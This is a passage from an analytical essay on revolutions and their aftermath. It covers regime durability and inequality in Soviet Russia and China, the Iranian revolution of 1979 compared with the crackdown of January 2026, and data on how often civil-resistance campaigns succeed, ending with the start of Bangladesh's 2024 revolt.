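Their explanation for the long survival begins with a new government that is weak and radical. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the big cities, and a cautious government in that position would have looked for allies. The Bolsheviks instead abolished private property and repudiated Russia's foreign debts. Such measures provoke enemies at home and abroad, and seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. The war destroys some regimes, such as the one in Hungary. In those that survive, it leaves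 behind three things that protect them:

- The leaders stick together, because they have fought the same enemies and regard leaving as treason. This makes splits at the top rare.
- The army and police are new, and veterans of the struggle run them. This makes coups and refusals to shoot less likely.
- The war gives the government a reason and an opportunity to destroy rival parties, churches, landowners and other independent groups. This leaves protesters with nobody to organise them.

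The German invasion of June 1941 was about as hard a test as any government has faced. Stalin had ignored repeated warnings, whole divisions disappeared in the first weeks, and he withdrew to his country house. By one account, when other Soviet leaders came to see him there, he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They did not, although defeat in the First World War had helped to bring down the tsar. Gordon Tullock's argument that dictators mainly have to fear the people around them seems not to have applied here. Leon Trotsky, who had commanded the Red Army, had also declined to break with Stalin in the 1920s, although Levitsky and Way think he might have won then.

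Fear might explain this as well as loyalty does. Stalin had large numbers of senior officials and officers shot in the late 1930s, and Levitsky and Way take the absence of a split in response as a sign of cohesion. The theory is hard to test if loyal officials and terrified ones both count as evidence for it. Algeria is also difficult for the theory, because Levitsky and Way class it among the revolutions that compromised, avoided a counterrevolutionary war and so gained no firm foundation, yet they list the regime founded there in 1962 as never having fallen.

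Still, the theory helps explain why a population that had brought down one government in a week could not remove the next for 74 years. Petrograd's garrison changed sides in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks then took years of war to build an army that would stay loyal to them. A movement that captured an automated army might have that loyalty from its first day in power.

### Equal incomes, then unequal ones

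The same party that took power away from ordinary Russians also removed most of the income gap between them. In *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017) estimated how incomes changed. Household surveys miss much of what the rich receive, so the study combined them with tax records, national accounts and lists of the very rich. According to figures Quartz reported from this work, the top tenth of earners took about 46 percent of all income in 1905, about 21 percent in 1980, and about 46 percent again in 2015. The 1905 figure can only be rough, because Russia did not yet have a general income tax.

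The change back was fast. The top tenth's share of income rose from 25 percent in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, to 48 percent in 1996, as the new government sold or gave away state industry. According to the three economists' column for VoxEU, the poorer half's share fell from about 30 percent at the end of the Soviet period to less than 10 percent in the mid-1990s, then recovered to about 18 percent by 2015. The richest 1 percent's share rose from less than 5 percent to between 20 and 25 percent. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that by the mid-2010s rich Russians held as much financial wealth offshore as the entire population held inside the country.

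Novokmet and colleagues point out that the equality they find in Soviet incomes is partly artificial, because they can measure only money. A senior official might have had a modest salary along with a car and driver, a country house and access to shops closed to other people. These privileges came with the post, so he could lose them overnight and could not leave them to his children. A Soviet official was therefore powerful without being personally rich. In the 1990s, people with the right position or connections could finally turn control of a factory into ownership.

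These figures measure how much income the top tenth receives in a given year and do not trace family descent. Income could be about as concentrated as before but go to entirely different families, so the figures do not show that the old aristocracy came back.

### China's attempt to end inheritance

The old families are easier to trace in China than in Russia because the Communists recorded who they were. The Chinese Communists governed parts of the countryside with their own army for years before they won the civil war in 1949, and never went through a stage like the Petrograd soviet. Their leverage over the Nationalist government was military. The party organised villages, which supplied grain and recruits, and many Nationalist units surrendered or changed sides. The Communists already had a loyal army when they took Beijing, whereas the Bolsheviks had to build theirs in a civil war after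 taking power.

Land reform, which ran from 1947 to 1953, was partly meant to win over the villages. Local committees classed every rural household as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or hired labourer, according to how much land it held. They then took land, tools and cattle from the landlords and rich peasants, about 6 percent of the rural population, and gave them to the others. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) measured the result from local histories of 639 counties. Before the reform, landlord households owned about six acres a head, roughly six times as much as poor peasants. The Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 within five years. In about two-thirds of the counties, poor peasants ended up with slightly more land than the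 landlords.

The peasants did not own the land for long. The constitution of 1954 abolished private landownership, and communes took charge of the fields. Land reform had redistributed wealth but had not given peasants any power over the party, so they could not stop the party from taking the land back.

Class labels lasted much longer than the land holdings they were based on. Children inherited their fathers' labels, and the party used them to decide who got good jobs, party membership and education. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966, targeted any remaining advantages. The authorities closed almost all senior high schools and colleges until 1968, and most universities until 1972. Those that stayed open chose students by class label and political record. Officials also encouraged children to denounce their parents. The entrance examination did not return until the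 end of 1977.

### The landlords' grandchildren

Alesina and colleagues could follow families through all this because people still knew their class labels, and a 2010 national survey asked respondents which one their family had received. The economists divided most of the survey's 26,400 adults in rural counties into three generations by year of birth. They then compared people from landlord and rich-peasant families with others of the same age in the same county.

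Among people who grew up before the revolution, those from elite families were about 10 percentage points more likely to have finished secondary school, at a time when fewer than one rural person in ten had. As the revolutionaries had intended, that advantage disappeared in the next generation, born between 1940 and 1965. People from elite families in that generation earned about 18 percent less than their neighbours in 2010, were less likely to belong to the party, and had been more likely to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

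Their children, born between 1966 and 1990, earned 1,912 yuan a year (about 16 percent) more than their neighbours and had spent about nine months longer in school. The income gap was larger for people who had spent more of their careers in the market economy that began to develop after 1978.

The gap's exact size is less certain than its existence. The first version of *Persistence through Revolutions*, from April 2020, put it at 17 percent. The 16 percent figure comes from a March 2021 revision, and an August 2022 draft lowered it to 12 percent. A different sample or comparison group could explain the drop. The 2021 estimate excludes city residents and compares the grandchildren with non-elite households, while the 2022 draft compares them with the rest of the population. The gap in schooling stayed at a little over 11 percent in both 2021 and 2022.

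The families had no land or money to pass on in 1978, so Alesina and colleagues think they passed on skills and attitudes instead. Members of the generation that the party kept out of school were no worse at mathematics than their neighbours, and more of them scored in the top quarter on a reading test, which suggests that somebody taught them at home. Clan networks also survived the revolutions, so relatives may have helped each other find work or borrow money.

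The survey cannot show that the revolutions changed nothing in the long run, because nobody knows what the grandchildren would have earned if the landlords had kept their land. They might well have been much further ahead. Alesina and colleagues estimate that a Chinese person whose grandparents were in the top tenth of incomes has a 14.5 percent chance of being there too, compared with 10 percent if grandparents made no difference. The equivalent figures are 14.1 percent for the United States and 10.1 percent for Taiwan, although these assume that each generation resembles its parents to the same degree. The survey also leaves out families that fled abroad or died out, which may have differed from those that stayed.

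Chinese elite families had survived upheaval before. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that they persisted after the Ming dynasty collapsed in the seventeenth century, even though the regions with the most destruction suffered for a long time. Families that had seen more destruction apparently put more effort into preparing their sons for the civil service examinations, perhaps because people who have lost their property prefer to invest in something that nobody can confiscate.

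In *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* (2022), the political scientist Tomila Lankina uses archives and family memoirs to trace educated families from tsarist Russia into the Soviet professions. Tsarist law divided the population into estates, and nobles, clergy, merchants and townspeople generally had much better schooling than peasants. The Bolsheviks abolished the estates but still needed doctors, teachers and engineers, many of whom came from these better-schooled families. Lankina also finds that places where educated townspeople had lived under the tsars tended to have a larger professional class in Soviet times and more competitive politics after 1991.

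Her evidence about places is weaker than the Chinese evidence about people. A town with many merchants and teachers in 1897 also had schools, hospitals and a railway station, which could have helped people from any sort of family become doctors. War and industrialisation also moved millions of Russians in the meantime. The memoirs do follow particular families, but families that survived and did well were more likely to write them.

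None of these descendants got their families' power back. In rural China, most grandchildren of landlords do not come from households with a party member, which Alesina and colleagues treat as the new elite. Their income advantage is about 71 percent as large as that of party households, which implies an advantage of roughly 23 percent for party households. A landlord's grandson with a successful shop has regained some of his family's standing, but he has no more say than his neighbours in who governs China, and the party can now monitor all of them by computer.

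### What the levelling achieved, and the deaths

For a time, both revolutions gave poor people things that earlier governments had not. Russia's average income stayed at 35 to 40 percent of the Western European level from 1870 until the First World War, and reached about 65 percent after the Second. Novokmet and colleagues attribute this rise to rapid industrialisation, mass basic education, and slow growth in the West between 1914 and 1945. Russia then stopped catching up for forty years. In China, the expansion of basic schooling mainly benefited children whose families had never had much schooling.

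Tens of millions of people died, and most of them did not come from the old elite. Historians commonly estimate that the Russian civil war killed between 7 and 10 million people, mainly through disease and hunger. Between 5 and 8 million Soviet citizens died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, after the state had forced peasants onto collective farms and taken their grain. The secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone. In China, estimates of the number killed during land reform range from several hundred thousand to a few million, and the Cultural Revolution probably killed between several hundred thousand and two million. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to rapidly industrialise the countryside, killed between 15 and 45 million people.

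Equality probably did not require this. Taiwan also redistributed land between 1949 and 1953, and its government compensated the landlords with bonds and shares in state companies. Taiwanese farmers kept the land they received, though they gained little power because their government was also a dictatorship.

The Chinese famine shows most clearly how much the peasants needed political power. Officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain based on the inflated figures, and people starved in villages that had celebrated land reform less than ten years earlier. The peasants had no vote, no independent press and no organisation outside the party to object through. Mao remained chairman of the party until his death in 1976.

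## Iran in 1979 and in 2026: strikes, soldiers and the survival of a regime

Between January 1978 and February 1979, Iranians overthrew Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who had a huge army, a feared secret police and American support. In January 2026 they protested in every province against the Islamic Republic that had replaced him, and its forces killed thousands of people, most of them in two days. Strikers in 1978 cut off the oil that paid for the state, and the army eventually gave up, whereas in 2026 the oil kept flowing and the security forces continued to shoot protesters.

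### From mourning to strikes

On 7 January 1978, on the shah's initiative, a newspaper published an article defaming Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric who opposed the shah. Seminary students protested in Qom, merchants closed their shops, and five people died in clashes with the police. Shia Muslims commemorate a death after forty days, so on 18 February people in several cities held ceremonies for the five. More people died at those protests, and others commemorated them forty days later. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) traces this cycle until June, when it faded because many people had grown wary of the violence. While it lasted, the cycle helped protesters coordinate, because everyone knew the date of the next protest without an announcement.

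The protests revived in August, during Ramadan. A fire at a cinema in the oil city of Abadan killed more than 400 people, and the public blamed the shah, although the evidence points to Islamist militants. On 8 September soldiers killed 79 demonstrators in a Tehran square. The street protests then eased, and for a few weeks it looked as if the shah would survive.

Instead, the revolt moved into workplaces. Oil workers at the Tehran refinery had gone on strike on the day of the shooting. They returned to work after officials made concessions, but struck again in October, this time with elected strike committees and demands that included an end to martial law. By early November, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, a million government workers had also been on strike. The shah gave them raises of 25 to more than 100 percent, but many did not receive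 the money because Finance Ministry staff were still on strike.

### What the oil workers could withhold

The shah's government was a rentier state, funded by oil revenue that grew from less than $34 million in 1953 to more than $20 billion in 1977, according to the historian Ervand Abrahamian's *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution*. Such a government needs little from most of its people, but it badly needed its oil workers. They made up 2.3 percent of the workforce, or about 80,000 people, and perhaps twice that with subcontractors' employees. *Time* reported that a strike by 37,000 of them cost the government about $60 million a day, or roughly $1,600 per striker.

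Iran produced 5.8 million barrels of oil a day in July 1978. Production fell to 1.1 million in November, according to Resources for the Future's *OPEC and the World Oil Market*, recovered for a while, and stopped completely near the end of December. *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979* (Verleger, 1979) gives a figure of 445,000 barrels a day for January 1979, 92 percent less than in July.

Force could not restore oil production for long. In two southern oilfields, soldiers made people work at bayonet point, but the workers walked out anyway in mid-December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 resigned. Jafari describes in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* how the army and the ministries began to run short of fuel.

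The shortages also publicized the revolt, because censors who could keep demonstrations out of the newspapers could not hide a queue outside a petrol station. Everyone in the queue knew why it was there and knew that the others knew, which theorists call common knowledge.

The last refinery workers to join the strike were the operators in the process department, who kept the plant running. There were few of them, and Jafari thinks they felt responsible for the whole refinery. If machines replaced most of the other workers, a strike would depend on people like these operators.

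### How people judged their chances

Hardly anyone expected the shah to fall. Kurzman, a sociologist who wrote *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), notes that the CIA firmly concluded in October 1978, about a hundred days before the shah lost his throne, that he would keep it for the foreseeable future. The opposition was no better informed. Kurzman's *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004) describes a meeting that month between Khomeini and Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal who wanted to accept the shah's offer of elections. Khomeini insisted that the revolution would succeed completely, and soon. Bazargan was appalled by how little Khomeini seemed to care about practical obstacles, but joined him.

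Kurzman argues that people decided whether to join the revolt mainly by guessing what others would do. His witnesses describe people becoming more willing to join as the movement grew. A cement worker near Isfahan said that he spoke up once he was certain that the people were against the shah. If the collective-action problem alone explained their choices, a growing movement should have discouraged newcomers, since it could win without them.

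Safety in numbers explains part of this. Suppose the police can arrest a thousand people in a day. A marcher has a 1 in 10 chance of prison in a crowd of 10,000, but a 1 in 1,000 chance in a crowd of a million. For the woman in the earlier example, who counted prison as a $50,000 loss, the expected loss drops from $5,000 to $50. Few revolutions involve even 1 percent of a country's people, but more than 10 percent of Iranians marched on 10 and 11 December 1978, according to a passage quoted in Yee's 2010 review of *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*.

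Surveys of other movements, including East Germany's in 1989, also find that people who expect a big turnout are more likely to protest. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people already keen to protest may be more optimistic about turnout.

Kurzman goes further and doubts that any explanation of the revolution can succeed. He asks why the people who made it felt so confused if the state's weakness or the economy caused it. This seems too strong. Their confusion is good evidence that they did not march because they had noticed the state weakening, but a strike can empty a treasury whether or not the strikers know how much money it holds. Kurzman's evidence makes it hard to explain why millions joined in 1978 rather than in some other year. It casts much less doubt on explanations of why the government could not function after they did.

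### Why soldiers stop shooting

The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned on 1 February. On the night of 9 February air force technicians mutinied at a base in Tehran, and the Imperial Guard attacked them. Civilians came to help the technicians and took weapons from the armouries. On 11 February the senior commanders declared the armed forces neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks. The shah's last government fell that day.

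In *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), the British writer Katharine Chorley argued that a revolt cannot defeat a modern army that is loyal and free to use its full strength, so its success depends on whether the army will fight. She thought soldiers were most likely to waver after a lost war, or when they came from the same families as the crowd. Her claim can become circular if "loyal" just means that the army did not give way, so testing it requires signs of loyalty that are observable beforehand.

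The political scientist Eva Bellin argued in 2004 and 2012 that officers who owe their posts and income to the ruler personally are more willing to shoot than officers promoted on merit, who can expect to keep their careers under a new government. Bellin also thought that large peaceful crowds make an order to fire much riskier to obey.

A soldier faces the collective-action problem too. If he refuses alone, his officers may shoot him, but if his whole regiment refuses, nobody is left to punish him. Rulers therefore try to keep soldiers and commanders from finding out what the others would do. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan's study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, describes how rulers usually set up a second army to watch the first, fill important posts with relatives or members of a trusted sect, and have several security agencies spy on one another.

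These precautions are not equally effective in a revolt. Theodore McLauchlin argued in 2010 that pay and promotion keep officers loyal only while the ruler looks likely to survive, because an officer who expects him to fall has good reason to change sides early. Recruiting from a favoured group works better, since its members may expect the rebels to punish them whatever they do, but it also alienates everyone else in the armed forces.

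The shah relied mainly on loyalty that does not last. He paid his officers well and dealt with his generals separately to prevent plots, which also left them poorly prepared to act together after he had gone. Many of the rank and file were conscripts. Time reported in November 1978 that the generals doubted whether ordinary soldiers would obey an order to attack protesters with bullets and bayonets.

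Even so, 1979 is an imperfect test of Chorley's claim. The shah was ill and kept switching between repression and concessions, and after September he told his generals to avoid another massacre. Nobody knows what the army would have done in November if he had ordered one.

### How Khomeini's supporters took over

The coalition that brought down the shah included liberals, communists, left-wing guerrillas, merchants, students and feminists as well as clerics. Within three years, Khomeini's followers had pushed all the others out.

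Kurzman's account suggests that the mosques do little to explain how the revolt began, although the national organisation the clerics already had there is a common explanation. He finds that leading clerics at first turned protesters away because they feared the state, and that the radicals took over most mosques only as the movement grew. The radicals never considered the mosques safe, and the shah's forces did attack some. Parsa, in *Social Origins of the Iranian Revolution*, instead treats them as safe places where the whole coalition could gather. The mosques mattered much more in deciding who would run the country after the revolt.

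The oil strike was just as important. By late December 1978 it had left Iranian homes cold and the shah short of money, and the strike committees answered to nobody outside the industry. On 29 December Khomeini asked Bazargan to lead a five-man committee that would persuade strikers to produce enough oil for domestic use. More than 200 clerics supported the request, and strikers in the south agreed to follow Khomeini's edict. By late January Bazargan's committee oversaw almost the entire industry and even issued export permits. The oil workers had strong local committees but no national body that could refuse the request, so they gave up control of the strike before the shah's government fell.

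Jafari thinks they might have kept it with better organisation and clearer aims. An independent union could probably have bargained for more, but it seems unlikely that it could have defeated Khomeini, who had far more followers than anyone else.

Neighbourhood committees, many based in mosques, took over policing after February, and some had guns from the armouries. In March voters approved an Islamic Republic in a referendum that offered no other choice. In May Khomeini founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps because he did not trust the army he had inherited from the shah. By the end of the year a new constitution placed a senior cleric, the supreme leader, above the elected government and the armed forces.

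Bazargan became prime minister and helped to weaken the left. In the oil city of Ahwaz, the Marxists' share of seats on the strike committee fell from 35 percent to 15 percent after new elections. His government also imposed managers on the workers' councils that had grown out of the strikes. He resigned in November 1979, after students seized the American embassy. Parliament removed the first elected president in June 1981, and the authorities executed thousands of opponents over the following months.

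Iraq had invaded in September 1980. Jafari blames the end of the oil workers' councils on state repression and on the war, which helped to justify that repression and wrecked the refinery towns where the workers were strongest. The oil workers had removed the shah, but they ended up with less say in their refineries than they had during the strike. Levitsky and Way describe a similar pattern in other revolutions, where war gave new rulers a loyal army and a reason to destroy their rivals.

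### The killings of January 2026

The next revolt on this scale began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran protested over the currency's collapse. The protests reached all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities. Davidson College's *‘Nobody Expects Revolutions Until They Happen’* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Silvana Toska, calls them the largest since 1979. Nobody has a reliable count of the crowds, but The New Republic's *Size, Fear, Anger, Repression, and More* puts them at perhaps tens of thousands in one week, which would be far fewer than marched in 1978.

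On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, and its forces began killing far more people. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that these forces had fired assault rifles into crowds from rooftops, and that in Karaj, near Tehran, they had used tear gas to trap demonstrators in alleys before shooting them. Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026), summarising the mission's findings, adds that one Tehran hospital treated more than 700 people for eye injuries in three days. Witnesses described people being shot from behind as they fled. The mission concluded that many of these acts were crimes against humanity. Iranian officials blamed terrorists, the United States and Israel for much of the violence.

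The death toll is still disputed. The government puts it at 3,117. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, had identified more than 4,200 dead by September, at least 281 of them under 18, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *More than 4,200 Killed in the Suppression of Iran's January Protests*. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) reported 6,479 confirmed deaths at the end of January, with another 17,091 under review. The UN mission did not settle on a number but had strong grounds to believe that the true toll is well above the government's figure.

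Estimates of the death toll therefore range from about 3,100 to more than 23,000. The upper figure is correct only if every case under review was a real and separate death, which is unlikely. The lower figure is certainly too low, because the official list omits people whom provincial authorities and state media had named as dead.

Iran Human Rights could date 3,356 of the deaths it confirmed to 8 and 9 January. The Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi counted 2,781 people killed in the whole revolution of 1978 and 1979.

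The Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia under their command, did most of the killing on those two nights. Both fit the theory of how rulers prevent defection. They are separate from the regular army, and the Basij recruits through mosques. Membership can bring jobs and university places, and men who have fired on crowds have reason to fear any new government. No large unit is known to have changed sides. In Bangladesh in 2024, by contrast, the prime minister lost power despite the killing of some 1,400 people because the ruling system, including parts of the military, quickly split, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

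The protesters also lacked the leverage that protesters had in 1978, because no strike stopped the flow of oil. The same was true of the previous wave of protest. In *How would we know if we were witnessing a revolution in Iran?*, Kurzman observed in December 2022 that strikes had not affected the government's oil revenue and that the security forces looked committed.

### Five months without the internet

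The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that the internet shutdown lasted more than five months and that the UN mission called it the longest nationwide shutdown on record. People with Starlink satellite terminals could get around it, but the terminals were mostly in big cities, so much less is known about what happened elsewhere.

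Governments that cut the internet usually do so to stop people from organising, but it does not always work. Egypt's government tried it in January 2011, and the political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo then spread to more places. He suggested that people who could no longer follow events from home went outside to find out more.

A shutdown also hides what the security forces do. Anita Gohdes found in a 2015 study of the Syrian civil war that the government killed significantly more people while the network was down. In Iran, the shutdown hid the killing from people who were about to protest. Witnesses told Iran Human Rights that many who went out on 9 January did not know how many had died the night before. Some might have stayed at home if they had known, so the blackout may have kept the crowds larger that evening while making them easier to kill. The blackout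 seems to have helped the government mainly because its forces were willing to shoot.

### What the war changed

President Donald Trump had told the protesters that help was on its way. On 14 January he told reporters that the killing had stopped. American and Israeli forces did not attack until 28 February, when the streets were quiet. Age of Revolutions (2026) calls this the worst of both worlds, because the uprising got too little support and the war that followed had no political plan.

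Air strikes on the first day of the war killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 8 March a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since, although officials publish written messages in his name. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes a committee of six men, at least three of them current or former Guards commanders, who make the main decisions. Hossein Taeb, the head of the Basij, largely controls security at home. His followers have rallied in city squares every night since the war began, which leaves protesters nowhere to gather. They have also handed out rifles to loyalists.

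It is unclear whether the war also made Iranians more loyal. Hindustan Times reports that it strengthened patriotic feeling. A *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika published in Russian argues that it united the regime but not the society. American strikes gave people reason for anger, including one that hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. But Kurzman pointed out in April that the shutdown had left no systematic information about public opinion, so there is little evidence for either claim.

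The American blockade has cut Iran's oil exports roughly as much as the strikers cut production in 1978. Exports averaged about 260,000 barrels a day in September 2026, a sixth of the prewar level. In the second quarter the economy was 10 percent smaller than a year earlier. The government has survived this so far, which suggests that losing oil money was not enough by itself to bring down the shah. His opponents had also shut down the ministries and banks and cut off the army's fuel, and they could offer to restore them if he left. The blockade has not turned Iranian officials or soldiers against their superiors, and overland trade still brings in goods and some hard currency.

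In late 2026 the government appears secure against its population, though not against another round of war. It executed at least 29 men between March and August in connection with the protests, and more than 70 other people were at risk of execution. Daily life has become freer in some ways. Upscale restaurants in Tehran serve French wine, and some officials' daughters increasingly leave their hair uncovered. The government can withdraw these freedoms whenever it likes, and Iranians have no more power to remove it than they had in January.

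## Uprisings since 1900: how often they win, and who governs afterwards

The revolutions in Russia, China and Iran each replaced one unaccountable government with another, but three cases are too few to show what revolutions usually do. Larger datasets are more encouraging. About half of the mainly peaceful campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or win independence have succeeded, and many of the countries where they succeeded became democracies. However, the success rate has fallen sharply since 2010. Young protesters brought down governments in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar in 2024 and 2025. An old party is now back in office in Bangladesh, a new party holds a huge majority in Nepal, and a colonel governs Madagascar.

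### Counting campaigns and victories

In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who then studied terrorism, attended a workshop on peaceful resistance and suspected that its success stories were exceptions. Maria Stephan, another participant, suggested testing this, and the two built a dataset of mass revolts. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes their rules. To be included, a campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people and aim to remove a regime rather than reform it. It counted as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its largest turnout, without material aid from abroad. Chenoweth and Stephan therefore excluded the American civil rights movement and counted India's independence struggle as only a partial success, because the British took too long to leave.

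The first version of the dataset covered 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and became the basis of the book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns by 2019, of which 565 had ended. Among those 565, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 33 percent failed, while 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded and 61 percent failed. The rest had limited success.

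Success means that the ruler fell or the territory became independent, regardless of who governed next. The dataset therefore counts the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a nonviolent success. About 40 percent of the campaigns labeled nonviolent also had a violent fringe.

### What the success rates leave out

A new movement's chances are probably worse than these figures suggest, because the dataset leaves out movements that are stopped while they are still small. Suppose 100 movements start, and the police break up 60 of them before 1,000 people have gathered. If 20 of the other 40 win, the dataset records a success rate of 50 percent, but only 20 percent of the movements that started have won. Better surveillance could stop more movements early without lowering the recorded rate.

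The comparison between peaceful and armed revolts has a different problem, because rebels choose their methods. People may march where they expect the police to hesitate, and take up arms where the government has already massacred marchers, as Syria's did in 2011. Armed campaigns would then fail more often even if violence made no difference. Chenoweth answers that the gap remains after controlling for regime type, repression and military strength. But Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the book's data and found misreported results and estimates that changed under modest, reasonable adjustments. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, though they do not claim that peaceful protest backfires. Alexei Anisin, cited in Wikipedia's *3.5% rule*, argues that the dataset omits failed peaceful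 uprisings and successful violent ones. Chenoweth has since added cases and corrected errors.

It seems safe to say that most armed revolts fail. Whether the same rebels would have done better unarmed is much less certain.

### The 3.5 percent rule

Chenoweth's best-known finding is that no government in the original data had survived a campaign that drew at least 3.5 percent of the population at its peak. In the United States, that would be nearly 12 million people. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) calls the number a description of past movements and a rule of thumb, though activists often treat it as a target. Most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent. Bahrain's movement failed even though more than 6 percent of the population joined, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception.

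Crowd size may also be partly a result of a movement's strength. Chenoweth notes that good organisation often comes before a huge turnout, and that such crowds usually have much wider support among people who stay at home. *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) raises the question of when so many people would be able to protest peacefully. A government that shoots early may never face such a crowd. In Iran in January 2026, 3.5 percent of the population would have been more than three million people, and estimates of the actual turnout were far lower.

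### Why revolts now fail more often

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, with a peak of 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded, and 8 percent of armed revolts have. Chenoweth's research group, the Nonviolent Action Lab, reports that mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower category, have failed about 90 percent of the time since 2010.

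In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success mainly to changes in the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it drew only 1.3 percent. Movements relied more on marches and less on strikes, which do more damage to a government. Social media let them assemble a crowd before they had an organisation that could plan or negotiate, and helped the police identify them. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns after 2010 had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and this gave governments an excuse for repression.

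By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the security forces, which change sides less often than they used to. In Belgrade in 2000, policemen ignored an order to fire on a crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Governments have since trained their forces to resist this impulse, purged officers they doubted, and brought in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia. Personal ties to the crowd are unlikely for foreign soldiers and impossible for armed robots.

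Better records might account for some of the decline. A small march that failed in 1930 may have left no trace, while one that failed in 2015 probably appeared online. This would make older movements look larger and more successful than they were. Better records explain the drop since the 1990s less well, because journalists already covered most revolts by then.

### From victory to democracy

Chenoweth and Stephan also checked what kind of government each country had five years after its campaign ended. The country was a democracy after 57 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns but fewer than 6 percent of successful violent ones. The result for violent campaigns fits the long-lived dictatorships that Levitsky and Way found after violent social revolutions, but the result for nonviolent campaigns seems to contradict the claim that revolutions rarely redistribute power.

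Two other studies had similar findings. Mauricio Rivera Celestino and Kristian Gleditsch (2013) found that nonviolent campaigns against autocracies made a transition to democracy substantially more likely, especially in favourable international conditions. Violent campaigns made a new autocracy more likely. Markus Bayer, Felix Bethke and Daniel Lambach (2016) found that democracies survived substantially longer if a nonviolent campaign had helped to create them, and suggest that people who have had to build coalitions and settle disputes peacefully carry those habits into the new system.

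Their study covers only countries that became democracies, so it leaves out victories like Khomeini's. Favourable conditions also helped many of the successes, which came in Eastern Europe around 1989, when the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies and membership of the European Union looked possible. A revolt in 2026 gets much less help of that kind.

Mark Beissinger is more pessimistic about recent revolts in *The Revolutionary City* (2022). He compiled 345 revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014 and traced how revolution moved from the countryside to capital cities. A rural rebel army takes years to build, but a city crowd can bring down a government in weeks if enough different people join it. These people often agree only that the ruler must go. Beissinger calls this a negative coalition, and in survey data from Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 he found that most participants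 were only weakly committed to democratic values. The new leaders also inherit the old state, with its judges, police and business interests, and then quarrel. Viktor Yanukovych, whom the Ukrainian protesters had kept out of the presidency, won the 2010 presidential election.

However, *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) cites research by Sirianne Dahlum that links socially diverse movements to more lasting democracy. The two findings could both be right if diversity helps movements whose members have worked together for years, as in Poland's Solidarity union, more than it helps movements that formed within two weeks.

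### Who gets the land

In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), Michael Albertus collected data on land reform since 1900 and found that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies do. He argues that large-scale reform requires rulers who do not depend on landowners, and few courts or legislatures that could block them. Either a revolution or a coup can create these conditions. In Peru, the generals who took power in 1968 broke up most of the large estates without any popular uprising.

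Governments that hand out land often keep control over the people who receive it. After Mexico's revolution, the ruling party gave peasants roughly half of the country's farmland, mostly as communal plots that they could not legally sell or mortgage. The peasants depended on officials for credit and for permission to use the land, and the party held the presidency until 2000. Albertus's *Property Without Rights* (2021) argues that such restrictions are often deliberate.

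Land is only one kind of wealth, so this does not mean dictators are more generous in general. Democracies mostly redistribute through taxes, schools and pensions, as Britain slowly did after 1867.

### Bangladesh: free elections and an old party

The revolt in Bangladesh began in July 2024 over a quota that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Student coordinators announced protests on Facebook and in messaging groups, and the protests continued when the government cut the internet for several days. The police and supporters of the ruling Awami League killed hundreds of people that month, and the killings brought many more onto the streets. The army enforced a curfew at first, but in early August its commanders decided that soldiers would not shoot civilians to keep Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in power. She fled to India on 5 August.

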